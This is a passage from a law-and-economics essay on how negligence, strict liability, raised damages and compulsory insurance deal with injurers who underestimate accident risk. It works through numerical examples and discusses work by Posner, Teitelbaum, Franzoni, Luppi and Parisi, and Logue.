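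The calculation assumes that courts can tell which accidents the missing care caused. A witness might say how high a ball flew, but in many accidents nobody knows whether more care would have prevented the harm. Common-law courts then usually require the plaintiff to show that the negligence more likely than not caused the harm. In the running example, the missing care accounts for more than half of accidents only if the injurer spends less than 1.5. If statistics are the only evidence, an injurer can spend 1.5 on care and never pay damages, leaving society with a total cost of 11.5. Injurers with accurate beliefs have as much reason to do this as optimists. Courts sometimes reverse the burden of proof and presume that the negligence caused the harm. If the injurer can't rebut the presumption, the full jump returns.

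Two later papers qualify the objection. Hylton (2015), in *Causation and Care in Tort Law*, finds that a negligence test that takes causation into account can induce too much or too little care, depending on the probabilities of the other events that help cause the accident. Tabbach (2008), in *Causation and Incentives to Choose Levels of Care and Activity*, adds the level of activity to the model and finds that injurers obey a standard set slightly above optimal care, despite small errors in estimating damages. A slightly optimistic injurer makes much the same mistake as one that slightly underestimates damages. Tabbach's result therefore suggests that mild optimism could be harmless even with a causation requirement, but it gives no similar assurance for an injurer that misses half the risk.

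So the limit of 1/4 depends on courts making a negligent firm pay for the whole accident. If they make it pay only for the harm caused by its lack of care, a negligence rule corrects for optimism barely better than strict liability does.

### When the injurer doesn't know the standard

An injurer also needs to know the standard of care. Suppose a court is equally likely to require a care level of 3, 4 or 5, and a negligent injurer pays for the whole harm.

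| Belief ratio (k) | Care chosen |
|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 |
| 0.26 to 0.4 | 3 |
| Below 0.26 | About 1.5 or less |

Under a vague standard, injurers with accurate beliefs spend too much on care, because one more unit removes the last chance of being found negligent. Economists have long known about this effect. A moderate optimist gives that last chance less weight and spends the right amount. A stronger optimist takes only 3 units of care, although a clear standard of 4 would have kept it at 4 until k fell to 1/4. The vague standard replaces one large drop in care with several smaller ones. It does the most good when injurers miss about half the risk, and whether they do is a matter of luck.

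The causation requirement changes this result as well. If courts award only the harm that the missing care caused, an injurer with accurate beliefs no longer gains much by taking extra care to be safe. Facing the same three possible standards, it spends about 3.1 on care, and an optimist spends less.

A firm may also be sure of the standard but wrong about it. Courts often define due care as whatever precautions are worth their cost, and leave the injurer to work out what those are. Posner considers an injurer who expects the court to share his own view of the probabilities. At k = 0.64, such an injurer calculates that due care is 3, spends 3, and is surprised when the court finds it negligent. Its care is the same as under strict liability at every value of k, so the jump has no effect. Its activity is worse, because it runs four rounds instead of three. It expects to owe nothing after spending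 3, so each round seems to cost 3 instead of the 7 it would expect under strict liability. The net result is a loss of 1, compared with a gain of 2.25 under strict liability.

Negligence is therefore robust to optimism mainly when someone other than the injurer has already specified what due care requires. A driver who believes he could safely do 50 in a 30 zone still knows the speed limit. A firm using a new technology may have to work out what care is due from its own risk assessment, which its optimism distorts.

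### Lowering the standard

At k = 0.16, the injurer prefers to be negligent. It thinks that falling short will cost 3, so it won't pay 4 to comply. But it would pay 3. If the court lowers due care to 3, the injurer is willing to obey, and its care rises from 1 to 3. (At exactly 3 it is indifferent, so a cautious court would set the standard a little lower.)

| Belief ratio (k) | Care under a standard of 4 | True total cost | Highest standard obeyed | True total cost under it |
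|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 1 | 13.5 | 3 | 9.25 |
| 0.09 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 2 | 10.3 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 25 | 1 | 13.5 |

A lower standard recovers most of the loss, but never all of it. Teitelbaum proves that if an injurer won't obey a standard set at optimal care, no other standard will make it take that much care. The same logic applies with a belief ratio. An injurer that expects to pay 3 if it is negligent will never spend 4 on care to avoid that. It will obey a standard of 3, and so spend too little, but it will ignore a standard of 4 or 5.

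The court must also apply its standard to injurers who judge the risk correctly. Under a standard of 3 they too spend 3, which raises the total cost for each of them from 9 to 9.25, a small loss compared with the 4.25 saved on each injurer with k = 0.16. If every injurer is one of these two types, the lower standard reduces total cost overall as soon as more than about one in 18 is an optimist. If all the optimists had k above 1/4, lowering the standard would be a mistake, because they would have obeyed the higher one anyway.

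Luppi and Parisi propose something similar but rely on a different mechanism. In *Más allá de la Responsabilidad*, the Spanish version of *Beyond Liability*, they consider a driver and a pedestrian who can both prevent an accident and are both optimistic. Each knows that people in general are too optimistic but doesn't see it in himself. The court can hold the driver to the care of an unbiased person, or it can "forgive" his optimism by requiring only the care that a person of average optimism would think reasonable. It uses the average so that drivers can't escape liability by claiming to have been unusually optimistic.

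If the court doesn't forgive him, the driver will fall short of the standard, because he believes that the care he has chosen is already enough. The pedestrian can foresee this. He expects the driver to be found negligent and to pay for the accident, so he takes no care himself. If the court does forgive the driver, the pedestrian bears his own losses and becomes careful. Parisi and Luppi give a numerical example, on an arbitrary scale:

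| | Driver's care | Driver's activity | Pedestrian's care | Pedestrian's activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.045 | 0.35 | 0.045 | 0.35 |
| Negligence, optimism not forgiven | 0.0625 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Negligence, optimism forgiven | 0.039 | 1 | 0.048 | 0.32 |
| Comparative negligence, not forgiven | 0.039 | 1 | 0.039 | 1 |

Forgiveness lowers the driver's care from 0.0625 to 0.039 and leaves his activity far too high. The improvement comes from the pedestrian, who starts to take care and crosses the road less often. There is no such improvement when victims can do nothing to protect themselves, as when a plane hits someone's house.

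Parisi and Luppi see product liability as already forgiving some users' optimism, because manufacturers must often design for customers who misjudge the danger. In 1977 a New Mexico court excused a crane manufacturer that had warned operators to stay ten feet from power lines, even though it could have cheaply insulated the crane against electric shock. A later case overturned that approach, forgiving the operator's optimism and putting the duty on the manufacturer, which knew the product better.

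A court that lowers the standard of care to allow for optimism can lower it too far. The proposal sets the standard at the care a typical optimist would think justified, which is 1 at k = 0.16 in the running example. The injurer would have spent 1 anyway, so this standard doesn't increase its care, whereas a standard of 3 would have tripled it. At k = 0.36, the proposal does harm because it lowers the standard to 2 for an injurer that would have obeyed a standard of 4. The best lower standard is the highest one the optimist will obey, but a court would have to know how optimistic injurers are to find it.

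Parisi and Luppi describe their analysis as informal and say that a general proof would need a formal model. Luppi and Parisi published such a model in 2016 and concluded that forgiving optimism "may often" be the most effective way to correct it. Their 2013 working paper said this was true only "in some circumstances". The earlier, more cautious wording fits the running example better, because a driver who knows the standard, and who would pay for the whole accident if he fell short of it, needs no forgiveness unless he underestimates the risk by more than three quarters.

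Luppi and Parisi also prefer comparative negligence, under which a careless injurer and a careless victim share the loss, to contributory negligence, under which a careless victim recovers nothing. Economists traditionally treated the two rules as equivalent because both parties take due care in the standard model, so the court never has to divide a loss between two careless people. The division matters when optimism leads people to take less than due care. An injurer that expects victims to be careless expects to pay nothing under contributory negligence, so it has no reason to take care. Under comparative negligence, the injurer and the victim each expect to bear a share of the loss. In the numerical example, comparative negligence raises the pedestrian's care from 0 to 0.039 without any forgiveness.

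Sharing the loss still weakens the incentive to comply. If the injurer in the running example expects to pay only half the loss, that discount multiplies with the discount from its optimism, and it takes due care only if k is at least 1/2. Comparative negligence also leaves the activity levels of both the driver and the pedestrian far too high.

### Courts that overestimate the risk

Judges and jurors decide after an accident whether the injurer was careless. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more likely, and easier to foresee, than it seemed beforehand, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. If this bias leads courts to demand too much care, it might seem to make up for injurers who think too little care is enough.

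Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect of hindsight on negligence with 76 Stanford undergraduates. Each student listened to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city with a new drawbridge. In winter, ice or debris could get caught under the bridge and flood the riverbank, causing $1 million in damage. The city could employ an operator for $100,000 a year to raise the bridge in time. The operator was therefore worth hiring if the annual chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent, and Kamin and Rachlinski instructed the students to decide on that basis.

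One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. A second group heard nearly identical testimony as a trial. The city had not hired anyone, a barge and ice had blocked the river, and a flooded bakery was suing the city. A third group heard the same trial, but the judge also instructed them to think about how events could have turned out differently.

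Of the 25 students at the planning hearing, 6 (24 percent) would have hired the operator. Of the 26 at the ordinary trial, 15 (58 percent) held the city liable for not hiring one. So did 14 of the 25 who heard the judge's warning (56 percent), so the warning had no detectable effect. Most of the students who knew about the flood therefore held the city liable for a decision that three quarters of those who didn't know about it had also made.

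The students also gave higher probabilities in hindsight. Kamin and Rachlinski's subgroup averages imply a mean estimate of about 9 percent before the flood and 13 percent after it, a ratio of roughly 1.4. This figure is rough because the answers were skewed and clustered on either side of the 10 percent cutoff. Some students may have decided on liability first and then picked a number to match. They also decided alone, without jury discussion or instructions on the burden of proof, which may have enlarged the difference.

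Suppose hindsight bias leads the court in the running example to multiply the accident probability by a factor b. The court then sets due care at √(25b) − 1, and the injurer complies only if k is at least b/4. At b = 1.4, the standard rises from 4 to about 4.9, and the minimum k for compliance rises from 0.25 to 0.35. An injurer with accurate beliefs would respond by spending too much on safety, as Kamin and Rachlinski expect injurers to do when courts are harsh. But an injurer with k = 0.3, which would have obeyed a standard of 4, finds 4.9 too expensive and spends about 1.7. Hindsight bias therefore makes compliant injurers spend too much and leads more optimistic ones to ignore the standard, so it doesn't offset this kind of optimism. And if courts award damages only for the harm that negligence caused, an optimist's care stays at √(25k) − 1 however high the standard is.

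The experiment can't establish that the students at the trial were the ones who were wrong, because the river is fictional and its true flood risk is unknown. Kamin and Rachlinski raise the possibility of a "foresight bias", in which people underestimate the likelihood of things that haven't happened yet. In that case, the students at the planning hearing were too optimistic and the trial verdicts were closer to the right standard. The city would still have been surprised by the verdict, much like Posner's injurer who expects the court to share his beliefs.

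Reid Hastie and Kip Viscusi reported in 1998 that judges are less susceptible to the bias than jurors, so b may be closer to 1 in a trial without a jury. But other experiments have found a stronger bias when the outcome is more severe. If that holds for courts, they would overshoot most after the worst accidents, which are the cases where an injurer's refusal to take due care does the most damage.

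*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias from outcome bias, the tendency to assume that someone who caused an accident must have been careless. Outcome bias doesn't involve probabilities, and it could lead a court to find an injurer negligent that did everything the court would have asked for. The injurer then pays for some accidents even when it takes due care, as if it were partly under strict liability, so it gains less by complying. Hindsight also makes the standard less certain as well as higher. *Hindsight Evidence* reports that courts have no consistent approach to whether an outcome may count as evidence about the decision that led to it. In the drawbridge trials, people who heard the same testimony divided almost evenly, so a firm in the city's position could hardly have predicted the verdict.

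Comparative negligence offers some protection against standards that are too high. According to *Relative Fault and Efficient Negligence*, it lets parties violate an excessive standard when that is socially desirable, because sharing the loss reduces the penalty for falling short. But an optimistic injurer decides whether to comply using its own low estimate of the risk. When the loss is shared equally, the share of the risk it must perceive in order to comply rises from b/4 to b/2. At b = 1.4, an injurer that underestimates the risk by a third would choose to be negligent.

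## Can courts correct optimism by raising damages?

A court can't easily change an injurer's beliefs about the risk, but it can raise the damages. If an injurer perceives only a fraction k of the true risk, the court can award the harm h divided by k. The injurer then expects to pay k·p(x)·(h/k), which equals p(x)h, so it weighs each precaution as an accurate injurer would. In the running example, where the harm is 25, an injurer with k = 0.16 spends only 1 on care when damages are 25, but spends the optimal 4 when damages are 156.25.

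Damages that exceed the harm are called overcompensatory, and punitive damages are the familiar example. Franzoni notes that the traditional economic argument for them is that some injurers escape liability. If victims sue one time in four, quadrupling the award restores the injurer's incentive to take care. The belief ratio scales the injurer's expected liability in the same way as the chance of suit, so the same kind of multiplier corrects for optimism.

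A multiplier also corrects the activity level, which a negligence rule can't do. Once damages are 156.25, the injurer with k = 0.16 expects each round to cost 9, which is its true cost. It therefore stops after two rounds and society gains 4 on net, whereas with damages of 25 it ran four rounds and society lost 18.

### Teitelbaum's adjustment

Teitelbaum gives a formula for injurers who lack confidence in their estimates. Let l be the loss, p the true accident probability and δ the degree of ambiguity. Let a be the share of the remaining weight that the injurer puts on an accident, which is 1 − α in the earlier notation. The amount to add to damages is

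η = δl(p − a) / (δa + (1 − δ)p).

The denominator is the probability the injurer acts on. In the numerator, δ(p − a) is the true probability minus the one he acts on, and multiplying it by l gives the expected damages he overlooks. Dividing by the denominator converts these overlooked damages into an addition to the award. The addition is positive if a is below p, because the injurer then gives an accident too little weight, and negative if a is above p.

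If δ = 0.36, a = 0.1, p = 0.2 and l = 25, the injurer acts as if the risk were 16.4 percent, so he expects damages of 4.1 instead of 5. To make up the shortfall of 0.9, the court adds 0.9/0.164, or about 5.5, to the award, which raises it to 30.5.

The award given by the formula varies with the injurer's care, because p depends on care. If the court announces a fixed award of 30.5, this injurer spends only 3.4. A fixed award would have to be 39.1 to make this injurer spend 4. The formula produces optimal care only if the court recalculates the award for each level of care, from 37 for an injurer that took none down to 30.5 for one that spent 4. The court then has to know how careful the injurer was and how care affects the risk, and strict liability was attractive partly because courts didn't need to know either.

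A fixed award can move a pessimist's care further from the optimum. A complete pessimist with the same δ overestimates the risk but still takes too little care, as the earlier table showed. At optimal care, the formula reduces his damages to about 10.2. If the court fixed damages at that amount, his care would fall from 3 to 1.6.

### Finding the right multiplier

To set a multiplier, a court needs to know k, which depends on beliefs it can't observe. It might look at a firm's internal risk estimates, but a single estimate isn't enough. A firm that estimates a 20 percent risk at 10 percent may be halving every probability or subtracting 10 points from each. If it halves them, doubling damages is exactly right. If it subtracts, its care is already optimal at 4, and doubling damages raises it to 6.1. Doubling also stops the firm from running a third round that isn't worth its cost, but the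 extra care costs more than this saves, so the net social gain falls from 3 to about 2.8.

The court must also announce the multiplier as a number. Optimistic injurers don't know they are optimistic, so if the law merely promised to raise damages in proportion to each injurer's optimism, they would expect no increase and behave as before.

Existing doctrine makes this harder. Courts in the United States commonly justify punitive damages by the injurer's recklessness, and Franzoni quotes a phrase used about the Ford Pinto, "a conscious disregard of the probability" of injury. Franzoni thinks a court might see an optimistic firm this way, since its level of care looks reckless to anyone who believes the risk is higher. But a firm that sincerely believes the risk is tiny hasn't consciously disregarded a large one, so the most sincere optimists have the strongest defence against damages meant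 to correct their optimism.

### Injurers who judge the risk correctly

Courts usually have to apply one rule to many injurers. Suppose half of them are optimists with k = 0.16 and the other half are realists, who judge the risk correctly. Damages of 156.25 lead the optimists to take optimal care, but the realists now spend 11.5 on care. The realists' total cost is 13.5, the same as the optimists' when damages were 25. Raising damages therefore shifts the loss from the optimists to the realists, and the average cost stays at 11.25. Considering only care, the best single award is 62.5. Optimists then spend 2.2 and realists 6.9, and the total cost is about 10.1 for each.

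The effect on activity is different. At damages of 156.25, a realist expects each round to cost 24, so it gives up the activity, although two rounds would have produced a net gain of 4. Optimists continue, so the multiplier drives out only the injurers with the best judgement. It can still be worthwhile, because uncorrected optimists do so much damage. If half the injurers are optimists, the average injurer produces a net gain of 2 under the multiplier, compared with a net loss of 7 under ordinary damages. In this example, the multiplier is better than ordinary damages if more than about 15 percent of injurers are this optimistic.

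Raising damages under a negligence rule avoids the problem with realists, because they take due care and never pay the award. The increase can also be smaller, since the injurer needs only enough incentive to meet the standard.

| Belief ratio (k) | Damages needed under strict liability | Damages needed under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 39.1 | 25 |
| 0.36 | 69.4 | 25 |
| 0.16 | 156.25 | 39.1 |
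| 0.04 | 625 | 156.25 |

The figures for negligence assume that the injurer knows the standard and that a negligent injurer pays for the whole accident. If courts award only the harm that the missing care caused, they have to multiply damages by 1/k, as under strict liability. Realists still aren't affected, and everyone who complies still runs four rounds, whatever the multiplier.

### Injurers who ignore the risk or can't pay

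A multiplier has no effect on an injurer that thinks the risk is zero, because it expects to pay nothing however large the award. Posner's injurer with a fixed cutoff thinks this once the probability of an accident is at or below the cutoff. In the earlier example with a harm of 108, an injurer that ignored probabilities of one in four or less spent 2 on care instead of 6. It would still spend 2 if the court awarded ten times the harm.

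Higher damages do affect an injurer that ignores a risk only when its expected loss is small. Suppose the accident probability is 1/x², where x is spending on care, the harm is 4, and the injurer ignores any risk that would cost it 2 or less in expected damages. It spends only 1.4 on care, which is enough to reduce expected damages to 2, although the optimal amount is 2. If the court doubles the award, the injurer must spend 2 to bring expected damages down to the same cutoff. Larger awards may therefore increase care by a firm that dismisses a risk as too small to matter, but not by one that thinks the accident can't happen.

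The injurer must also be able to pay. An injurer with k = 0.16 needs assets of 156.25, more than six times the harm, for the corrected award to have its full effect. With assets of 100, it spends 3 on care. With assets of 25, it could pay for the harm in full, but the multiplier has no effect and it still spends 1. The greater the possible harm, the fewer firms can pay a multiple of it. Compulsory insurance could make more money available, but the insurer's estimate of the risk would also matter.

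### Mistake or reasonable disagreement

Dividing the harm by k assumes that somebody knows the true probability, and with a new technology perhaps nobody does. Franzoni cites a RAND Corporation estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive billions of miles, which could take hundreds of years, to demonstrate their full reliability. Meanwhile, a manufacturer and a pedestrian can reasonably disagree about how safe the cars are, even when they look at the same evidence.

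Franzoni asks which liability rule the injurer and the victim would choose together. Under strict liability, care depends on the injurer's beliefs. Under negligence, the victim bears the loss if the injurer takes due care, so Franzoni argues that courts should set due care according to the victim's beliefs.

Suppose an accident would cause a harm of 25. If the injurer spends x on care, the victim thinks the accident probability is 1/(1+x), and the injurer thinks it is 64 percent of that. Under negligence, the injurer spends 4 and the victim expects to lose 5, for a total of 9. Under strict liability with ordinary damages, the victim is fully compensated and expects to lose nothing. If the injurer still spent 4, it would expect to pay 3.2 in damages, for a total of 7.2. It spends 3 instead, which lowers its expected total to 7. Measured by their own beliefs, the two are together better off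 by 2 under strict liability. Franzoni proves that strict liability is better whenever the injurer thinks harm less likely than the victim does at the level of care that negligence would produce. Negligence is better if the injurer thinks harm more likely than the victim does at the level of care that strict liability would produce.

Damages above the harm increase the parties' joint gain further. When the injurer spends 3 on care, it thinks the chance of an accident is 16 percent, while the victim thinks it is 25 percent. For each extra dollar of damages, the injurer therefore expects to pay 16 cents and the victim expects to receive 25 cents. Franzoni compares the extra damages to a lottery ticket that is worth more to the victim than it costs the injurer. The gain is limited because higher damages also make the injurer more careful, and an overcompensated victim, who profits from an accident,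 values the extra damages less when an accident is less likely.

This reason for raising damages depends on how likely the parties think an accident is, not on how well they think precautions work. An injurer whose estimate of the accident probability is always 10 percentage points below the victim's takes the care the victim would want, but Franzoni's rule would still raise the damages it pays.

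In the running example, the award that maximises the parties' joint gain is h/(2k − 1), where k is now the injurer's estimate divided by the victim's. This award can be far larger than h/k, the award that corrects a mistake about care.

| Injurer's estimate divided by victim's (k) | Award that corrects care | Award that maximises the joint gain | Care under the larger award | Total cost if the victim is right |
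|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27.8 | 31.3 | 4.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.64 | 39.1 | 89.3 | 6.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.52 | 48.1 | 625 | 17.0 | 18.4 |
| 0.505 | 49.5 | 2,500 | 34.5 | 35.2 |

When k is 0.5 or less, the joint gain keeps growing as the award rises, so there is no best amount. Franzoni rules out such cases with technical assumptions that the running example doesn't satisfy.

### When a large award is only a bet

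At k = 0.64, the larger award makes the injurer spend 6.6 on care, although the victim thinks 4 would be the right amount and the injurer thinks 3 would be. Compared with ordinary damages, the larger award raises the total of care and expected harm from 9.25 to 9.9 if the victim is right about the risk, and from 7 to 8.7 if the injurer is right. It wastes resources in either case, and the two would agree to it only because each expects to profit at the other's expense.

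The usual economic test can't detect this problem. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and economists normally let people judge their own gains. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares two trades that pass this test. In the first, Alice likes apples, Bob likes bananas, and they swap fruit. In the second, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks there is a one-third chance, and they bet a dollar each. The mathematics is identical, but unlike tastes, beliefs can be wrong. Ann and Bill can't both be right, and no single belief would give them both a reason to bet.

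Gilboa and colleagues therefore add a requirement that, besides everyone affected wanting a change, there must be some single belief that would lead them all to want it if they shared it. Nobody has to hold that belief. The test allows people who disagree to share risks. In one of their examples, an entrepreneur thinks her company has a 90 percent chance of success and an investor thinks it has a 30 percent chance. He puts up $1 million for half of a $9 million profit, which is worthwhile for him at any chance above about 18 percent. Both would accept the deal if they agreed on 50 percent, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

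Franzoni applies this test to liability rules. Switching from strict liability to negligence passes when the parties favour it, because both would gain if the victim's beliefs were correct. Switching from negligence to strict liability with ordinary damages also passes, because both would gain if the injurer's beliefs were correct. Raising damages above the harm can fail, because even on the most favourable belief, that an accident was certain before the increase, the additional care can't prevent more than the whole harm. At k = 0.505, the award of 2,500 makes the injurer spend 32 more on care to prevent a harm of 25, which no belief could justify.

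This limit is lenient. The award of 89.3 at k = 0.64 passes because the parties could in theory both believe that care of 3 leaves a 28 percent risk and care of 6.6 reduces it to 13 percent, although neither does. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, propose a stricter test, under which each party must think that everyone involved gains. The award of 89.3 fails this test on both parties' beliefs, since each thinks the change increases the total cost. The smaller award of 39.1 also fails because the injurer thinks the additional care is wasted, although the victim's actual belief supports the award. Gilboa and Samuelson, however, suggest in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that even the original test may be too narrow for people who are unsure of the probabilities.

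For both parties to gain from a larger award, the victim must also pay the injurer in advance. Raising damages from 25 to 89.3 increases the injurer's expected cost from 7 to 14.1, while the victim expects to make a profit of 8.5, so the payment must be between 7.1 and 8.5. Customers can make this payment through the price of a product, and Franzoni extends the model to products sold in competitive markets. The owner of a house under a flight path has no such arrangement with the airline. Between strangers, the sum of the two parties' expectations still improves, but the injurer expects to lose and would oppose the rule.

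### Why Teitelbaum and Franzoni rank the rules differently

Teitelbaum suggests that negligence may do better than strict liability for unsure injurers, while Franzoni prefers strict liability for optimistic ones. The injurer with k = 0.64 shows why they differ. Teitelbaum judges each rule by the care it produces, using the true probabilities. If the victim's belief is the true one, negligence is better because it costs 9 and strict liability costs 9.25. Franzoni values the damages according to each party's own beliefs. The injurer expects to pay 4, and the victim values the same damages at 6.25. The difference of 2.25 reduces the cost of strict liability from 9.25 to 7, which makes strict liability the better rule.

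The choice between the two depends on whether the injurer's lower estimate deserves to count. Franzoni requires beliefs to be compatible with the available evidence. A firm that misreads its own records doesn't meet that condition, and treating its low estimate as a source of joint gain would reward the mistake. Without such records, it is harder to call the firm wrong. Franzoni mentions AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as fields where consumers may reasonably be sceptical of new products, and recommends strict liability with overcompensatory damages in those fields.

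Much behavioural work on product liability assumes that consumers misjudge the risk. Franzoni points out that its argument for strict liability with ordinary damages, like Shavell's restaurant example, assumes that producers judge the risk correctly. The argument therefore does not apply when producers are optimistic.

The reason for raising damages also affects who can receive the extra money. It can go to either the victim or the state if the aim is to correct an injurer's mistake about care, because the injurer pays the same amount either way, but it must go to the victim if the aim is to give a worried victim something he values. Franzoni's version also requires the lawmaker to know what both sides believe, and assumes that neither side can manipulate this information. In practice, a rule that paid more to frightened victims and charged more to confident firms would give both a reason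 to exaggerate the danger.

### Posner's objection

Posner objects that correcting biased beliefs requires a standard of welfare other than people's own preferences. Economists usually infer what is good for people from what they choose. If an optimist chooses to spend 3 on care and a court pushes him to spend 4, the court overrides his choice and so can't use that choice to show that he is better off.

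The distinction between tastes and beliefs answers part of the objection. The injurer wants to keep its costs down, and it spends 3 on care because it has the probabilities wrong, not because it has a taste for that level of care. If it knew the true probabilities, the same wish would lead it to spend 4. This answer is convincing when accident records can establish the true probabilities. Otherwise, the court would just be replacing the injurer's guess with its own.

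The objection still applies when the victims are third parties who never agreed to bear the injurer's mistakes, provided the injurer is strictly liable and compensation is full. A victim is then as well off after an accident as before, and the injurer with k = 0.64 bears the whole cost of its own error, paying 9.25 on average when it could have paid 9. Raising damages protects the injurer from its own mistake, which is as paternalistic as it would be if there were no victim.

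The objection loses its force when victims bear part of the loss. Money can't fully compensate someone for a permanent injury, and it can't compensate the dead at all. Suppose damages can compensate for only 15 of the 25 in harm. If the injurer's optimism raises the accident probability from 20 to 25 percent, it adds 0.5 to victims' expected uncompensated loss. A court that raises damages to prevent this is protecting the victims' preferences, so it doesn't need a theory of what is good for the injurer. It still has to decide which estimate of the risk to use, but it has no reason to use the injurer's, since the injurer escapes part of the loss.

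Victims also bear part of the loss when the injurer can't pay. If the injurer with k = 0.64 has assets of only 9, it spends 1.4 on care, the chance of an accident is 42 percent, and victims bear an expected uncompensated loss of 6.7. They have a strong claim to more protection, but raising the award can't provide it, because the injurer already stands to lose everything it has.

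## Can insurers or disclosure rules correct the injurer's beliefs?

A court that raises damages to correct an injurer's optimism has to work out how far the injurer underestimates the risk. Liability insurance can avoid that problem because the insurer sets the premium from its own estimate of the risk. An insured injurer pays a known premium now instead of damages that it doesn't expect to owe. If taking more care lowers the premium, the injurer has a reason to be careful even if it thinks an accident is almost impossible.

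Suppose an insurer in the running example covers the full harm of 25 and charges a premium equal to the true expected harm at each level of care.

| Care | Premium | Total cost with insurance | Total cost an uninsured injurer with k = 0.16 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 4 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 10.3 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 9.6 | 6.6 |

With insurance, the injurer spends the optimal 4 on care whatever it believes about the risk, because raising care from 1 to 4 costs 3 and lowers the premium by 7.5. Without insurance, the same injurer would expect that increase to save only 1.2 in damages, so it would stay at 1. The insured injurer also stops after the optimal two rounds, because each round now costs it 9.

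Nobody needs to know k for this to work, and realists don't overspend on care as they do under a damages multiplier. The injurer also needs much less money, since the premium at optimal care is 5, while the multiplier required assets of 156.25.

### Why the purchase must be compulsory

The injurer with k = 0.16 expects to pay 3 if it stays uninsured and 9 if it buys insurance, so it won't buy. Even an injurer with k = 0.9 expects to pay only 8.5 without insurance. An injurer that dislikes risk might accept a premium that seems a little too high, but the most optimistic injurers, which would benefit most from the insurer's estimate, are the least likely to buy.

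People who know the odds may also buy little insurance if it is expensive. Franzoni (2026), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, gives the example of a mildly risk-averse person with an income of $70,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of losing $50,000. If insurance costs 30 percent more than the expected loss, he insures only $8,969 of the $50,000.

*In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation*, by the legal scholar Kyle Logue (2016), argues for compulsory liability insurance in reply to Brian Galle, who prefers to charge firms for risk before harm occurs. Logue imagines a company whose widgets each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 million in harm. The expected harm is $100 per widget, but a company with only $2 million in assets counts just $20, because it can't lose more than it has. Charging the company $100 per widget in advance would make it take the full expected harm into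 account, and Logue regards insurance premiums as a private version of such a charge. But companies that can't pay for the harm have little reason to buy coverage beyond the value of their assets, and companies that underestimate the risk won't pay a fair premium. Logue therefore concludes that the government must require insurance, with coverage close to the actual risk.

Compulsory insurance is a form of ex ante regulation, but the regulator only has to make firms buy a policy. Insurers set the price, and Logue expects them to do it better than an agency would because they have more data on losses and compete for customers.

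Premiums might also influence managers who ignore distant liabilities. An executive who expects to leave before any lawsuit has little reason to worry about damages, but the premium is due this year. Galle doubts that insurers would change such managers' behaviour, because lenders also lose money when a judgment bankrupts a company, yet they do little to make their borrowers safer. Logue replies that lenders have many other risks to watch, while liability claims are a liability insurer's whole business. His research suggests that insurers already do a good deal to reduce their customers' liability risk. That research is better evidence than the analogy with lenders, though insurers' efforts don't show how many accidents they prevent.

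### What the insurer has to know

A premium replaces the injurer's estimate of the risk with the insurer's, so it helps only if the insurer's estimate is better. Logue argues that competition keeps premiums accurate because an insurer that charges too much loses customers, but competition does less to stop an insurer from charging too little. If three insurers estimate the risk at 80, 100 and 120 percent of its true level, an injurer that must buy insurance will choose the cheapest and spend about 3.5 on care. An insurer that underprices car accidents will soon learn of its mistake from claims, but one that underprices a rare catastrophe may not learn of it for decades. Insurers of a new technology such as AI also have few past losses to learn from.

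The insurer must also be able to see how careful the injurer is. If it can't, the premium can't depend on care, and an injurer with full cover has no reason to be careful. In the running example an accident is then certain, so the insurer must charge 25 to break even. That is also the total cost per round, compared with 13.5 when the injurer with k = 0.16 had no insurance. The high premium stops the activity, because none of the five rounds is worth 25, but society loses the gain of 4 that two careful rounds would have produced.

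Insurers usually deal with this problem by leaving part of the loss with the customer. That restores some incentive to take care, but less for an optimist than for a realist, because the optimist underestimates the chance of having to pay the uninsured part. If the premium doesn't depend on care and the injurer bears half of any loss, a realist spends about 2.5 on care and an optimist with k = 0.16 spends 0.4.

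Even when insurers can observe care, they don't price each customer separately. They sort customers into pools with similar risks and charge everyone in a pool roughly the same premium. Logue sees this as an advantage, because finer sorting costs more than it is worth. But it weakens the incentive for any precaution that doesn't move a firm into a cheaper pool. A discount for installing sprinklers, for example, doesn't reward hotels for training their staff. If four firms each pay the average of the group's expected harm, each keeps only a quarter of what its own care saves, so it spends 1.5 on care, as an uninsured injurer with k = 0.25 would.

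Suppose the premium responds to care, but the policy pays only part of the damages and the injurer can pay the rest. The injurer then acts on a weighted average of the insurer's estimate and its own. The table shows the result for k = 0.16.

| Amount covered (of 25) | Belief ratio the injurer acts on | Care | True total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 1 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.9 | 10.6 |
| 12.5 | 0.58 | 2.8 | 9.4 |
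| 20 | 0.83 | 3.6 | 9.04 |
| 25 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

A policy that covers half the harm achieves most of the benefit if the injurer can pay for the other half. An injurer with no assets beyond the policy ignores the uncovered harm, as any judgment-proof injurer would.

Partial cover is less of a problem if precautions reduce the size of the harm instead of its probability, as they do in Franzoni's model. Suppose a hotel must pay the first $1 million of any fire loss, and sprinklers would reduce the loss from $20 million to $5 million. The hotel pays $1 million after a fire either way, so the whole saving from sprinklers goes to the insurer, which can pass it on through a lower premium. The hotel will then value sprinklers using the insurer's estimate of the risk, even if the hotel itself is very optimistic.

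A mandate also lets insurers decide who may operate, since a firm that none of them will cover is effectively banned. Logue points out that governments have been unwilling to accept this result for drivers, and that most American states have pools to cover those whom private insurers reject. Subsidies could keep premiums affordable while still charging careless firms more than careful ones. A refusal to insure may mean that the activity is too dangerous to be worthwhile, or that the insurer knows too little to set a price.

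### What insurance costs

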